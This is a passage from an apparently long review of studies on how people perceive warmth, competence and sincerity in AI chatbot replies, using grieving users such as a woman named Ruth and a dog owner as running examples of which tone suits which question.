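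Judgments of warmth follow another pattern, since a system can seem well-meaning without seeming to feel. In nine studies reported in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) found that people saw AI systems as warmer when the systems pursued interests aligned with human ones, and as more competent when they operated without human oversight. The systems included a smart vacuum cleaner and a chess program. In *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people rated language models about as warm as other humans, and more competent. Together with the survey by Ladak and colleagues, this suggests that people can rate a chatbot about as warm as a human while rating it no more able to feel pain than a rock.

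### What warm wording changes

The most detailed test is *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, in which Kadambi and colleagues had 115 people, with an average age of 21, hold more than 2,000 short exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. About half talked to versions that varied in warmth and competence, and rated each on 7-point scales. The table shows how much ratings changed when the researchers raised one quality from its minimal to its maximal level.

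| Rating | Change with more warmth | Change with more competence |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | +2.83 | +0.86 |
| Competent | +0.40 | +2.97 |
| Shared my feelings | +1.68 | +0.45 |
| Could take my perspective | +1.33 | +1.02 |
| Human-like | +1.31 | no reliable change |
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Useful | +0.53 | +3.02 |
| Frustrating | −0.74 | −2.16 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence did not. Competence affected trust nearly four times as much as warmth did. It also did almost as much as warmth to convince participants that the chatbot could see things from their perspective, so Tilly's owner might feel understood by a precise answer about kidneys that contains no sympathy.

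Increasing warmth from minimal to medium raised human-likeness by about one point and trust by about half a point. Increasing it further, to maximal, did not reliably raise either. If the same is true of grief, one sentence of acknowledgement might help nearly as much as a paragraph.

The figures probably overstate the effect of tone alone. The chatbot's instructions defined warmth as friendliness, trustworthiness, kindness and sincerity, so the version with minimal warmth may have been worse than plain-spoken. The researchers also let the chatbot write each reply anew, without holding the facts constant. A single question measured whether the chatbot seemed "human-like", and a participant could find its style human-like and still be certain that it has no inner life.

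The other participants talked to versions that differed in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is understanding someone's point of view, and affective empathy is sharing their feelings. More affective empathy made the chatbot seem about half a point more human but had no effect on trust. More cognitive empathy raised trust by half a point. That looks encouraging for an assistant that shows it has understood the question without professing any feeling, but participants may simply have been getting better answers. The instruction to show more cognitive empathy barely changed how well they thought the chatbot understood them (+0.31) and raised their ratings of its competence more (+0.80).

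Kadambi and colleagues assigned each participant one topic. Those who discussed a personal topic (relationships or a healthy lifestyle) rated the chatbot as more human-like than those who discussed biology or American history, with averages of 4.09 and 3.32 in the half of the study that varied warmth and competence. They also felt closer to it and thought it shared their feelings more, but they did not trust it more or find it more useful. These are differences in average ratings, so they don't show whether warmth matters more when the topic is personal, which is what we would want to know about bereavement. Only 25 people in the whole study discussed relationships, and the topics did not include a death.

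*Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that competence matters most. Samson and Zaleskiewicz gave 400 US residents ten one-cent tokens each and let them send any number to another player. The experimenters tripled the tokens sent, and the other player could return any amount. Participants read that this player was a human or an AI agent, had a skill rating of 1 or 10 out of 10, and was either a partner who "wants what's best for you" or a self-interested opponent.

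Participants sent 6.3 tokens each to a well-meaning AI and a well-meaning human, 4.85 to a self-interested human, and 3.47 to a self-interested AI. Competence made a difference of less than one token. The researchers had instead predicted that competence would matter more than warmth for trust in an AI.

The two experiments used "warmth" to mean different things. Samson and Zaleskiewicz varied what the player wanted, and participants never heard it speak. Skill is also little use to the sender if the other player intends to keep the money. I think both results can be right, because people want to know whose side an adviser is on, and once they are satisfied about that, they care mostly about whether it knows its subject. If so, a cool tone is most harmful when it makes people doubt whose side the assistant is on. The widow might take a flat answer from a general-purpose assistant at face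 value, but if the assistant is run by the hospital that treated her husband, she could easily suspect that the hospital's lawyers had shaped the answer.

### Calling the assistant a companion

Users also form a view of an assistant before it replies. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or no video. One video explained how language models predict the next word, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as companions capable of real connection. Participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7.

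The companion video raised ratings of emotional capacities to 2.15, compared with 1.62 in the other groups, and ratings of cognitive capacities to 5.00, compared with 4.47. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing conclusions of their own. Half a point is a real shift in opinion, but an emotional rating of 2.15 is still close to the bottom of the scale and well short of a belief that the machine has feelings.

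Seeing more of a mind in language models did not lead people to trust them more, either. Viewers of the companion video trusted language models' output less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77). In a second experiment, 604 people answered factual questions, such as whether one can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The result might be different for a question about a dying parent, where feelings would matter more.

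That second experiment also provides weak evidence that dry replies can lower the mind people attribute to an assistant. Among those who saw the companion video, participants who had already worked through Theta's factual answers rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not. Viewers of the tool video showed a similar drop. But half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, which could explain the lower ratings without any effect of tone. Ratings of emotional capacities, which one would expect a cool tone to lower, did not change overall.

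### Is "dehumanizing" the right word?

People who call an assistant with a cool tone dehumanizing could mean that the user sees the assistant as a machine, that the user feels treated like an object, or that the user starts to see other people as machines. Haslam's idea of mechanistic dehumanization, seeing a person as an automaton, fits some of these meanings much better than others.

Seeing an assistant as a machine wrongs nobody and may even be useful. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched the video on how language models work were more careful when Theta contradicted itself. They gave the same answer as Theta in 57% of those cases, compared with 62% across all groups. In the first experiment, viewers of that video felt more positive about language models than people who had watched nothing, so knowing that an assistant is a machine need not make users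 like it less.

The complaint that a grieving user feels handled like an object is much more serious, but it also has the least evidence. None of these experiments asked participants whether a chatbot had treated them as a person. Haslam's account of medicine describes what critics complain about, but doesn't measure how patients feel after a particular conversation. The closest measurement is the frustration rating in the Gemini experiment, which fell by 0.74 with more warmth and by 2.16 with more competence. It is a poor substitute, because people can be frustrated without feeling like objects.

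There is reason to doubt that a cool tone is the main thing that makes an assistant seem to have less of a mind. People are offended at being processed largely because anyone else would have got the same treatment, and a sympathetic reply can be just as interchangeable. Suppose the widow asks whether the morphine hastened her husband's death, and the assistant offers condolences and a paragraph on the stages of grief. That warm reply could have gone to anyone. In the cool reply about Tilly, the assistant at least uses her name, answers her owner's question and remembers the other dog. If this is right, a study would need to vary how closely a reply fits the user's situation separately from how sympathetic it sounds.

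Most users believe that the assistant feels nothing, which might also make a cool tone hurt less, since indifference hurts when it comes from someone who could have cared. This protection would be weaker for someone who had come to think of the assistant as a companion, or who never chose to consult a machine. A bereaved relative who phones a hospital and gets an assistant could reasonably feel that the hospital has treated her as a case to clear, however kindly the assistant puts things.

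### When a warm machine makes people seem less human

*AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) argues that machines that seem to have feelings can lead people to see one another as machines. Its experiments suggest that this risk is a reason to use a cool tone rather than avoid one.

The proposed explanation is assimilation, in which people judge a category partly by an example they have in mind. Thinking about one politician caught in a scandal, for instance, lowers people's trust in politicians in general. In the same way, people see a machine that seems to feel as closer to human, but still less than fully human, so thinking about it lowers their view of humans in general.

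In one study, 651 people each read about one of three medical programs. EmpathicMind was a virtual therapist that responded to subtle emotions, InsightMind diagnosed illnesses from scans and records, and a third program summarised survey answers. Participants then rated people in general on statements such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The average score on the items measuring mechanistic dehumanization was 3.13 out of 7 among those who read about the therapist, 2.84 for the diagnostic program and 2.77 for the survey program. Participants thought InsightMind had more agency than the survey program but no more capacity to feel, and reading about it did not change their view of people.

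Two other studies measured choices with small but real consequences. In one, 280 people read an article that described AI as either able or unable to understand and respond to emotions. They then read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card, to be awarded by lottery. Of those who had read that AI was emotionally capable, 65% chose the Amazon card, compared with 52% of the rest. In the other study, 331 people read a description of a customer-service assistant that emphasised either that it adapted its tone to customers' emotional needs or that it summarised their details for a human operator. In the first group, 37% gave up a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of human staff, compared with 50% in the second.

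That last comparison is the closest to a difference in tone, but only the second description drew attention to handing the customer over to a human operator, which could itself have prompted some sympathy for the staff. In both studies, participants also rated AI and humans one after the other on the same 100-point scale, so part of the roughly five-point fall in human ratings in each study may reflect how people use a scale.

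Kim and McGill's study, which found the reversal, avoids that problem. They showed 451 people a video of the robot Atlas either dancing, which makes it look as if it has feelings, or doing parkour. In the basic version, people who saw it dance then rated other people as less human, with dehumanization scores averaging 3.32, compared with 2.99 after the parkour. Other participants also read a paragraph saying that the robot could see in infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision. In this group, dehumanization was lower after the dancing (2.83) than after the parkour (3.16). A robot with X-ray vision is evidently so unlike humans that people contrast themselves with it, much as they decide they are not very athletic when they compare themselves with Michael Jordan.

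It also counts against a simpler explanation that impressive machines make humans look inferior, because the robot with superhuman senses should then have made things worse.

Kim and McGill suggest that companies could apply this finding by making the difference between machines and people obvious, for instance by telling customers when they are about to speak to a real person. By the same logic, a warm assistant that is frank about being a machine might do less harm, but this is a guess because they tested exotic eyesight, not candour.

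The conditions in these studies were also very different from mourning. Participants watched or read about machines rather than talking to them, and the effects were small and measured within minutes. The people they judged were strangers who worked in warehouses and call centres. A warm assistant might conceivably make a bereaved woman a little less considerate towards a hospital receptionist, but it seems less likely to make her see her own sister as a machine.

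### Unease at a machine that feels

A warm tone could also make users uneasy about the assistant. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, gave 45 people a description of a supercomputer. Some read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, some that it could plan ahead and control itself, and some that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Participants then rated how uneasy, unnerved and "creeped out" they felt, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ordinary computer scored 1.22, the planning one 1.36 and the feeling one 3.27. The computer had no face or body, so its looks can't explain the difference, and Gray and Wegner noted that a chatbot that conveyed emotions might have the same effect.

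The sample was tiny, but the difference was very large. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found the same order in later online experiments. Participants found robots capable of feeling eerier than robots that could plan, and robots that could plan eerier than robots that were only tools.

Two things might explain why students nonetheless felt closer to a warm chatbot and less frustrated by it. People may have got used to talking machines since 2012. Or the difference may be that the supercomputer's description stated as a fact that it felt fear, whereas a warm reply only sounds like something a feeling person would write. Users can enjoy a warm tone without believing that the assistant has feelings, and the low ratings for emotional capacities suggest that most of them do. Unease might then set in only when an assistant claims to have feelings, for example by saying that it has been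 grieving for Tilly too. The Gemini experiment didn't measure unease, so it can't show whether either explanation is right.

Gray and Wegner also tested the reverse. They showed 44 people a picture of a man and described him as normal, unable to plan, or unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear. People found the man who couldn't feel more unnerving (2.88) than the normal man (1.88) or the man who couldn't plan (1.98). People seem to expect feelings from humans but not from computers, and to find either disturbing when it doesn't match that expectation. A cool tone would then bother people less in an assistant than in a doctor. A widow might find it chilling if her husband's consultant discussed the ventilator without emotion, but she would more or less expect the same words from an assistant. The comparison is imperfect because the man in the experiment could not feel at all, while a doctor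 who sounds flat may only be tired.

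## Do grieving people want a warm reply?

A widow may expect an assistant to sound unemotional and still wish it were warmer. Most mourners probably want some warmth when they write about the death itself and much less when they ask about paperwork, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers have collected many ratings of the sympathy in AI replies, but the raters were usually not the people in distress, and the distress was rarely about a death.

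### What onlookers prefer

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people in Canada and the United States. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences. Each came with a reply from a person and one from GPT-4, a model that then powered ChatGPT. Participants rated the compassion in both replies on a 5-point scale and chose the better one. For the first two experiments, the researchers picked the five most compassionate of ten online workers to write the human replies. For the last two, they recruited volunteers from a Toronto crisis line.

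Participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate than the human replies in all four experiments. In the third, GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 for compassion and the crisis volunteers' averaged 3.47. The lead was always larger for bad experiences than for good ones (0.85 points against 0.32 in the first experiment). When participants knew which reply came from the AI, the lead shrank by more than half but remained.

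These experiments don't show whether people in distress prefer a warm reply to a cool one, because they included no cool replies. The researchers asked both GPT-4 and the human writers for empathy. In the fourth experiment, GPT-4's widest lead was in caring (3.24 against 2.69), which included offering comfort and expressing concern. Its lead in understanding was less than half as large. Onlookers seem to prefer replies that express sympathy explicitly. The volunteers had trained for phone calls, where a voice or a silence can convey much of this sympathy, so they may have put less of it in writing.

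*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared a chatbot's answers to real patients' questions or complaints with those of professionals such as surgeons, neurologists and nurses. The chatbot scored higher for empathy in 13 of the studies, and dermatologists scored higher in the other two. Across the studies with usable numbers, the pooled standardized difference was 0.87 in favour of AI.

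The studies used different scales, so Howcroft and colleagues expressed each gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.87 means an average chatbot reply scores higher than about 81% of the professionals' replies. On a ten-point scale, the gap is roughly two points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 1.20, so the true average gap could be much smaller or larger, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

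None of the studies was about grief, though, and the raters were doctors, students, laypeople or patients judging replies to other people's questions. Fourteen of the 15 studies measured empathy with untested methods, often a single question, and Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias serious in six and moderate in the rest. All the pooled results come from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

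Some of the professionals' replies were probably cool in this report's sense. In one of the studies, health professionals judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies to questions on a public forum empathetic, but only 4.6% of the doctors' replies. Those doctors were answering strangers for free, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's replies were much longer. Length may explain part of the gap. In a study of questions about plastic surgery, ChatGPT's full replies beat those of surgeons and their staff, but its brief replies did not reliably beat them.

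Onlookers also have no question that needs an answer, so they judge a reply mostly by its kindness. Tilly's owner, by contrast, wants to know about the other dog. A mourner may also have read condolences many times that week, while an onlooker reads them once. Both differences suggest that onlookers overrate explicit sympathy, although mourners could need it more than onlookers would guess.

### What people want when they take part

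Experiments in which people talk to the chatbot themselves come closer to answering this question. In *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026) had 163 people chat for eight minutes, on any subject, with one of three versions of a chatbot. One was instructed to be warm and empathetic ("relational"), one kept to facts and tasks and avoided emotional language ("non-relational"), and one used the model's default style. People who got the warm version found it more human-like and empathetic, and felt closer to it. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, adds that they felt a greater sense of belonging and thought the chatbot more capable of emotion. The default version scored much like the factual one, so an assistant with no special instructions came across as fairly cool.

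In a second experiment, with 158 people, the chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones adapted from an exercise that makes strangers feel close. The personal questions led people to disclose more. People who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, meaning that it seemed to understand, validate and care about them, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it. Telari and colleagues varied the questions but not the disclosure itself, so the links from disclosure to responsiveness and closeness are only correlations. The warm style mattered more than the depth of the questions. If these results carry over to grief, warmth matters most when someone has just disclosed a great deal, such as by describing their father's last night, and a reply that ignores the disclosure misses that chance to be warm.

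The participants were mostly young Italians who had not been selected for a recent loss and had no particular problem to solve. An open-ended chat gives a chatbot little to be good at except company, which favours the warm version. Someone who needs to know whether a hospital can release a body before Friday can also judge the reply by whether it answers that question. The label matters too. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which participants felt closer to an AI than to a human only when the researchers labelled the AI as human.

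Surveys and interviews reach people with real troubles. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a six-month study, recruited 18 US adults who already used chatbots at least weekly for their emotional or mental health. Users of purpose-built mental health chatbots were also eligible, but all 18 participants used general-purpose ones. People evidently take their distress to the same assistant that helps them with letters and recipes, so a mourner is likely to ask it about both the loss and practical matters such as dealing with the bank.

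*Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what such users like and dislike. In April 2024 the researchers surveyed 270 people in 29 countries who used ChatGPT for emotional support. Nearly three-quarters rated it helpful or very helpful, and only one person called it no help at all. The sample explains some of this enthusiasm, because it excluded anyone who had used ChatGPT this way only once or twice, and so would leave out people who gave up after one cold reply.

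One respondent, a 20-year-old man, had written to ChatGPT about his father's death. He said it responded like "a human who genuinely cared about the loss of my father", and that he opened up more because he didn't feel he was a burden. He also said it didn't feel as if a real human was behind the messages. So he valued the warmth while knowing it didn't come from a person, and the absence of a person was part of what helped him. He is only one person, but the experiments leave out people in his situation.

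Others had the opposite experience. A 28-year-old woman said the first reply she got was "very cold and distant" and hurt her. A 31-year-old woman was disappointed by a cold, "official" response that urged her to seek medical help, and a 24-year-old man complained that ChatGPT had only told him to visit a doctor. Luo and colleagues suspect that the referrals came from safety rules built into ChatGPT, and that users mistook them for coldness in the model. "Cold" in such accounts may therefore describe the referral as much as the tone, since a user who asks for help and gets only a referral has reason to feel brushed off however it is worded. The cool reply about Tilly also recommends a vet, but only after answering the owner's question.

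A 28-year-old woman facing a life-changing decision asked ChatGPT for an outsider's view, and other users described its answers on personal dilemmas as objective and neutral. A relative deciding about a ventilator could easily want the same. A doctor can give an independent opinion kindly, so wanting an outsider's judgment isn't quite the same as wanting flat wording. But it does suggest that for some decisions a very emotional reply would seem to miss the point. By contrast, Luo and colleagues cite interviews with 19 users, some of whom described finding an "emotional sanctuary" in AI.

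### Between the loss and the paperwork

Grieving people may vary more from day to day than they do from one another. Stroebe and Schut (1999) proposed an account of grief that makes sense of this in *The Dual Process Model of coping with bereavement*. They objected to the "grief work hypothesis", the idea that people recover by confronting a loss and working through it, because they considered it vaguely defined and short of evidence, particularly across cultures and historical periods.

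Their model describes two kinds of stressors. Loss-oriented stressors concern the death itself. *Coping Styles Utilized during Suicide and Sudden Death Bereavement* gives the examples of the relationship with the person who died and the circumstances of the death. Restoration-oriented stressors come from having to live afterwards, such as legal and financial problems or a new role in the family. *My Tears Have Been My Food, Both Day and Night*, a paper that combines theology and psychology, adds the question of who will now file the taxes and buy the groceries.

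Mourners move back and forth between the two, which Stroebe and Schut call oscillation. They sometimes face a stressor and sometimes avoid it, and the avoidance is part of coping well. Stroebe and Schut write of the "dosage" of grieving, meaning that people need respite from both kinds of strain. On this view, a friend who lets a mourner talk about car insurance all evening may be doing her good, whereas the older view held that such a friend was helping her avoid the work of grieving.

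The model fits what some mourners report. In *How Do Drug-Death-Bereaved Parents Adjust to Life Without the Deceased?*, parents described focusing on the loss at first, then moving back and forth between active grieving and ordinary activities such as work. These interviews illustrate the model more than they test it. Stroebe and Schut themselves wrote in *Overload* (2016) that a major shortcoming of the model is its neglect of mourners who have more to deal with than anyone could manage.

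Suppose a woman called Ruth loses her father to lung cancer. She sits with him at the hospice until midnight and goes home to sleep, and he dies at four in the morning. Over the following week she asks an assistant three questions. The claims below about which tone suits each question are inferences, because Stroebe and Schut wrote about mourners rather than the wording of replies, and no known study has tested the match between tone and question.

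On Tuesday night she asks whether she let him die alone. This is a loss-oriented question, and it contains very little that an assistant can look up. "It is not possible to determine whether he was aware of your absence" would be true, but Ruth could hear it as a verdict. A warm tone fits better, provided that it doesn't lead the assistant to invent things:

> I'm so sorry, Ruth. You sat with him until midnight, and you had no way of knowing it would be that night. I can't tell you what he was aware of at four o'clock. If you ever want to ask, the nurse on duty may remember how he was.

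The assistant has no grounds for telling Ruth, "He knew you were with him in spirit," though it would comfort many people. Being both warm and truthful is hardest here because Ruth is asking for forgiveness as much as for information.

Suppose a woman whose father has died asks how many copies of the death certificate she needs and who will want one. A cool reply with a number, a short list and where to order the copies fits well. A paragraph about her father would interrupt her if she is using the paperwork as a rest from grief, or give her more to read if she already has too much to do. Some acknowledgement may still be welcome, but it can be brief. When Kadambi and colleagues raised a chatbot's warmth in steps, nearly all the gain in trust came with the first step.

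This division was less clear for the bereaved parents, because some of their practical adjustments sharpened the sense of loss, most strikingly the change in their own role as a parent. A form can do this too. Ruth may be composed until she sees that the death certificate gives the cause as pneumonia, when everyone had told her it was the cancer. If she writes back about that, she is asking both about a document and about how her father died. An assistant that had classed her as "doing admin" for the evening would now have the wrong tone.

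By Sunday she has phoned the nurse, who told her that her father's breathing had rattled and had stopped for long stretches. She asks the assistant whether he was suffocating. She wants a fact, though under the model a question about the loss might seem to need a warm reply. Doctors generally think the rattle comes from fluid that a dying person no longer swallows or coughs up, and that someone deeply unconscious is unlikely to experience it as choking. Pauses in breathing are also common in dying people.

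Answering plainly seems kinder here than leading up to the answer gently. If the reply opens with four sentences of sympathy, Ruth has to read all four before she learns whether he suffered, and she might well take the delay as bad news. Euphemism would leave her to imagine the rest. The assistant could answer in its first or second sentence, add that it understands why the nurse's description stayed with her, and offer to explain more. That offer follows from the idea of dosage, since she may want a single sentence one evening and the physiology a week later.

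One grieving daughter might want every message to begin with "I'm so sorry", while another might find the phrase unbearable after a few days. A study that shows each mourner one reply to one question and averages the ratings could easily find a mild preference for warmth that hardly any of them hold. Following the same people through several questions would be more informative, because it would show when their preferences change.

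### When warmth misfires

Some warm replies fail because the comfort they offer doesn't fit the situation. Almajed and ALdayel studied this in *Incongruent Positivity* (2025), using 745 Reddit posts, about half from forums for grief or stress and half from forums for relationship problems and general advice. Each post had two replies, the top-ranked human one and one by a language model. Trained annotators marked a reply as dismissive if it brushed the feeling aside ("Stop overthinking"), minimizing if it made the problem seem smaller with generic advice, and unrealistic if it promised too much.

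In the grief and stress forums, the annotators found 15.4% of the model's replies dismissive and 33.0% minimizing, compared with 7.0% and 26.8% of the human ones. The difference in minimizing is modest, but the two rates moved in opposite directions as the subject became more serious. People minimized in 56.8% of replies on the milder forums and 26.8% on the grief and stress forums, apparently because they noticed when "everyone goes through this" was no longer a kind thing to say. The model's rate rose from 19.4% to 33.0%.

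However, the model was very small (Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters), and it was compared with the reply that Reddit users had voted best. A leading assistant from 2026 would probably do much better. The annotators also agreed only fairly well about the grief and stress posts (a kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), although they agreed closely about the milder ones (0.88). Third parties evidently find it hard to decide whether "this will get easier with time" is comforting or belittling. Some of the paper's other percentages don't add up, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

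Almajed and ALdayel then fine-tuned (further trained) two somewhat larger models, using one set of examples with strong emotional reactions to people in distress and another with weak ones. After training on the strong set, the researchers' labelling software classed 53.4% of one model's replies to grief and stress posts as minimizing. After training on the weak set, it found no misplaced positivity in 54.2% of that model's replies. The software made many mistakes, so this is only a hint that more emotional training examples may not produce better comfort.

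People replying on the grief and stress forums more often mentioned a similar experience of their own. Someone who writes "I lost my dad in March too" shows a mourner that they know what this is like, without offering any cheerful advice. An assistant can't honestly say this, so it has to show that it has understood in some other way, and the obvious one is to use the specific details in the mourner's message.

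In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), 16 bereaved people chatted with AI simulations of someone they had lost. They cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. For one man, a single greeting that his stepfather would never have used spoiled the conversation. But the participants were judging how well the AI resembled someone they knew. Even if Ruth might forgive a simulation of her father for getting his birthday wrong, she would not forgive an assistant for being wrong about his breathing.

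A reply can also go wrong by offering advice. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 49 language models on how they handled conversations about emotional troubles, with grief as one of seven areas. The models did worst at "advice restraint", or knowing when not to give advice. Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the restraint score fell by 2.44 points on a 10-point scale, while the overall score hardly changed. Telling GPT-5 to listen and not solve the problem raised its score by 3.46 points, which suggests that the model can withhold advice but doesn't by default.

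An AI played the user in these conversations and other AIs did the scoring. On a set of real support conversations, their scores matched human judgments only loosely. The failing is still easy to recognise. An assistant could easily answer Ruth's question on Tuesday night with a list, telling her to write him a letter, join a support group and be kind to herself. These suggestions are well meant, but together they treat her guilt as a task. On Thursday, she did want a list. So neither restraint nor warmth can be a fixed setting, and the assistant's main skill is to tell which kind of question she has asked.

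### When sympathy turns into treatment

A reply can also be so concerned that it makes ordinary grief sound like an illness. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited 41 language models by sending them 19 short case descriptions and asking what they would recommend. Each case came in three versions, written as if from a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. One case, a control that probably needed no treatment, described an uncomplicated bereavement three weeks after the death of a spouse.

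When the question was open-ended, the models named an average of 5.0 interventions for the bereaved spouse. That was far fewer than the average of 11.8 across all 19 cases, but more than the 1.6 for the other control, a spell of ordinary stress. The interventions weren't all medical, because the count included helplines, organizations, books and podcasts if a model recommended them for support.

The models recommended supportive psychotherapy in 54% of their replies about the bereavement. On a scale from −3 (clearly wrong) to +3 (excellent), they rated it +2.8 as a first step, compared with +1.8 for no therapy. A mourner who wants someone to talk to might welcome the suggestion. But most people would expect sadness and sleeplessness three weeks after a husband's death, and a reply that quickly suggests therapy may make the widow think she is grieving wrongly.

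The models were more careful with complicated grief therapy, a treatment for grief that stays severe for a long time. They recommended it in 27% of replies to open-ended and therapy questions combined, but in 6% of replies to open-ended questions alone. Of the 246 replies that mentioned it, 211 either reserved it for grief that persists or noted that it wasn't needed yet. Flathers and colleagues conclude that the models mostly did not recommend treatment in the two control cases, and the figures support this for complicated grief therapy at least.

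The audit counted recommendations and did not measure tone. It also sent the questions directly to the models, without a consumer product's standing instructions and safety layers, which could make referrals more or less frequent. Every question was a request for a recommendation, unlike Ruth's. The complaints that Luo and colleagues collected suggest that this difference matters, because users who wanted to talk and got a doctor's number called the reply cold. Even a sympathetically worded suggestion of therapy can leave a mourner feeling that the assistant has passed her on to somebody else.

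If Ruth writes again after three weeks to ask whether it is normal to cry in the supermarket, a short answer would probably help her most. The assistant could tell her that this is normal and that nobody expects her to be over her loss. It could also mention changes worth seeing a doctor about, such as being unable to look after herself or thinking about ending her life.

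## Does sympathy from a machine seem honest?

A user who doubts an assistant's honesty may doubt that its information is true or that its sympathy is sincere. Suppose an assistant gives the owner of a dog named Tilly correct facts about kidney disease, but begins with a made-up claim: "I've been in tears over Tilly all morning." A vet who loved Tilly might offer sincere sympathy but falsely reassure the owner that no test could have caught the disease sooner.

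A cool reply mostly avoids the doubt about sympathy by not offering any. A warm one invites it, even when every fact is correct.

Researchers have rarely asked people directly whether a machine's sympathy is sincere. More often they show people a message, tell some of them that a person wrote it and others that an AI did, and compare the ratings. If the words are the same, any difference must come from what people believe about the author.

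### What an AI label takes away

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, had 1,454 people in the US each read one patient's question from a medical forum and a reply written by either a doctor or ChatGPT. The researchers told participants that the reply came from a doctor or from a chatbot, regardless of who had really written it. Participants imagined being the patient and rated the reply from 1 to 5.

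| Real author | Author named to participants | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Doctor | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Doctor | Doctor | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Doctor | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

The chatbot label lowered trust by 0.36 points, at least as much as it lowered perceived empathy (about 0.3). Participants may have considered a chatbot less qualified than a doctor, who has a licence and years of training, so the drop in trust doesn't mean they thought the chatbot was lying.

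Who wrote the reply mattered much more than who people were told had written it. Even when people knew that a chatbot had written a reply, they found it more empathic than a correctly labelled reply from a doctor. Again, these doctors were answering strangers on a forum. Coders who didn't know who had written each reply rated the doctors' replies as much more hurried (2.42 on a 3-point scale, against 1.11 for the chatbot's), the largest difference among the 13 features they rated. Patients may take an unhurried reply as a sign that someone has made time for them, although the chatbot wrote its reply in seconds.

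*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) also found that the label affects both kinds of honesty. In its first study, with 1,050 people, advice seemed less empathic (by 0.27 standard deviations) and less reliable (by 0.28) when participants thought it came from an AI. They found it just as easy to understand, so they were not marking it down on everything. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* similarly reports that once readers knew which therapy transcripts came from a human therapist, they rated those higher for factual correctness as well as empathy.

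In other experiments, people received replies about their own troubles, which is closer to a mourner's situation. For *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked participants to describe a difficult situation they had been through. Each then received a reply from Microsoft's Bing Chat or an untrained person, labelled, sometimes falsely, as written by an AI or a human. According to USC (2024), the researchers' university, the AI's replies made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Some participants also felt uneasy on learning that the sympathetic reply came from an AI, though people who already liked AI marked its replies down less.

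In the first study by Rubin and colleagues (2025), participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and received a reply. An AI wrote every reply, so the wording did not depend on the supposed author. Participants who believed another participant had written the reply found it more empathic than those who believed an AI had, by 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study at Stanford with 272 people and a newer model, and found a difference of 0.47. Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with more than 6,000 people in all. According to Hebrew University's summary, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), people found the same messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent them. Of these ratings, authenticity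 comes closest to measuring whether people think the sympathy is sincere.

### Understanding, feeling and caring

Sympathy can involve understanding what someone feels, feeling it too, and wanting to help. An AI label affects these unequally. In Zhao's replication, the label made little difference to how well the author seemed to understand the participant, but a larger difference to how much the author seemed to share the participant's feelings or to care. Rubin and colleagues found this pattern in their second study but not in their first.

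Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a narrower effect. Participants read advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it by people and half by GPT-4, and labelled as written by a person or an AI. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no reliable difference to any rating, perhaps because it was easy to miss. Nearly a third of the original participants could not recall who they had been told wrote the advice. In the second, with 500 people, the label appeared on every page beside a picture of a person or a robot. The AI label then lowered the rating for sharing the friend's feelings from 3.41 to 3.08 out of 5, and the rating for overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60. Ratings for understanding and caring also fell, but not by enough to pass the researchers' strict test.

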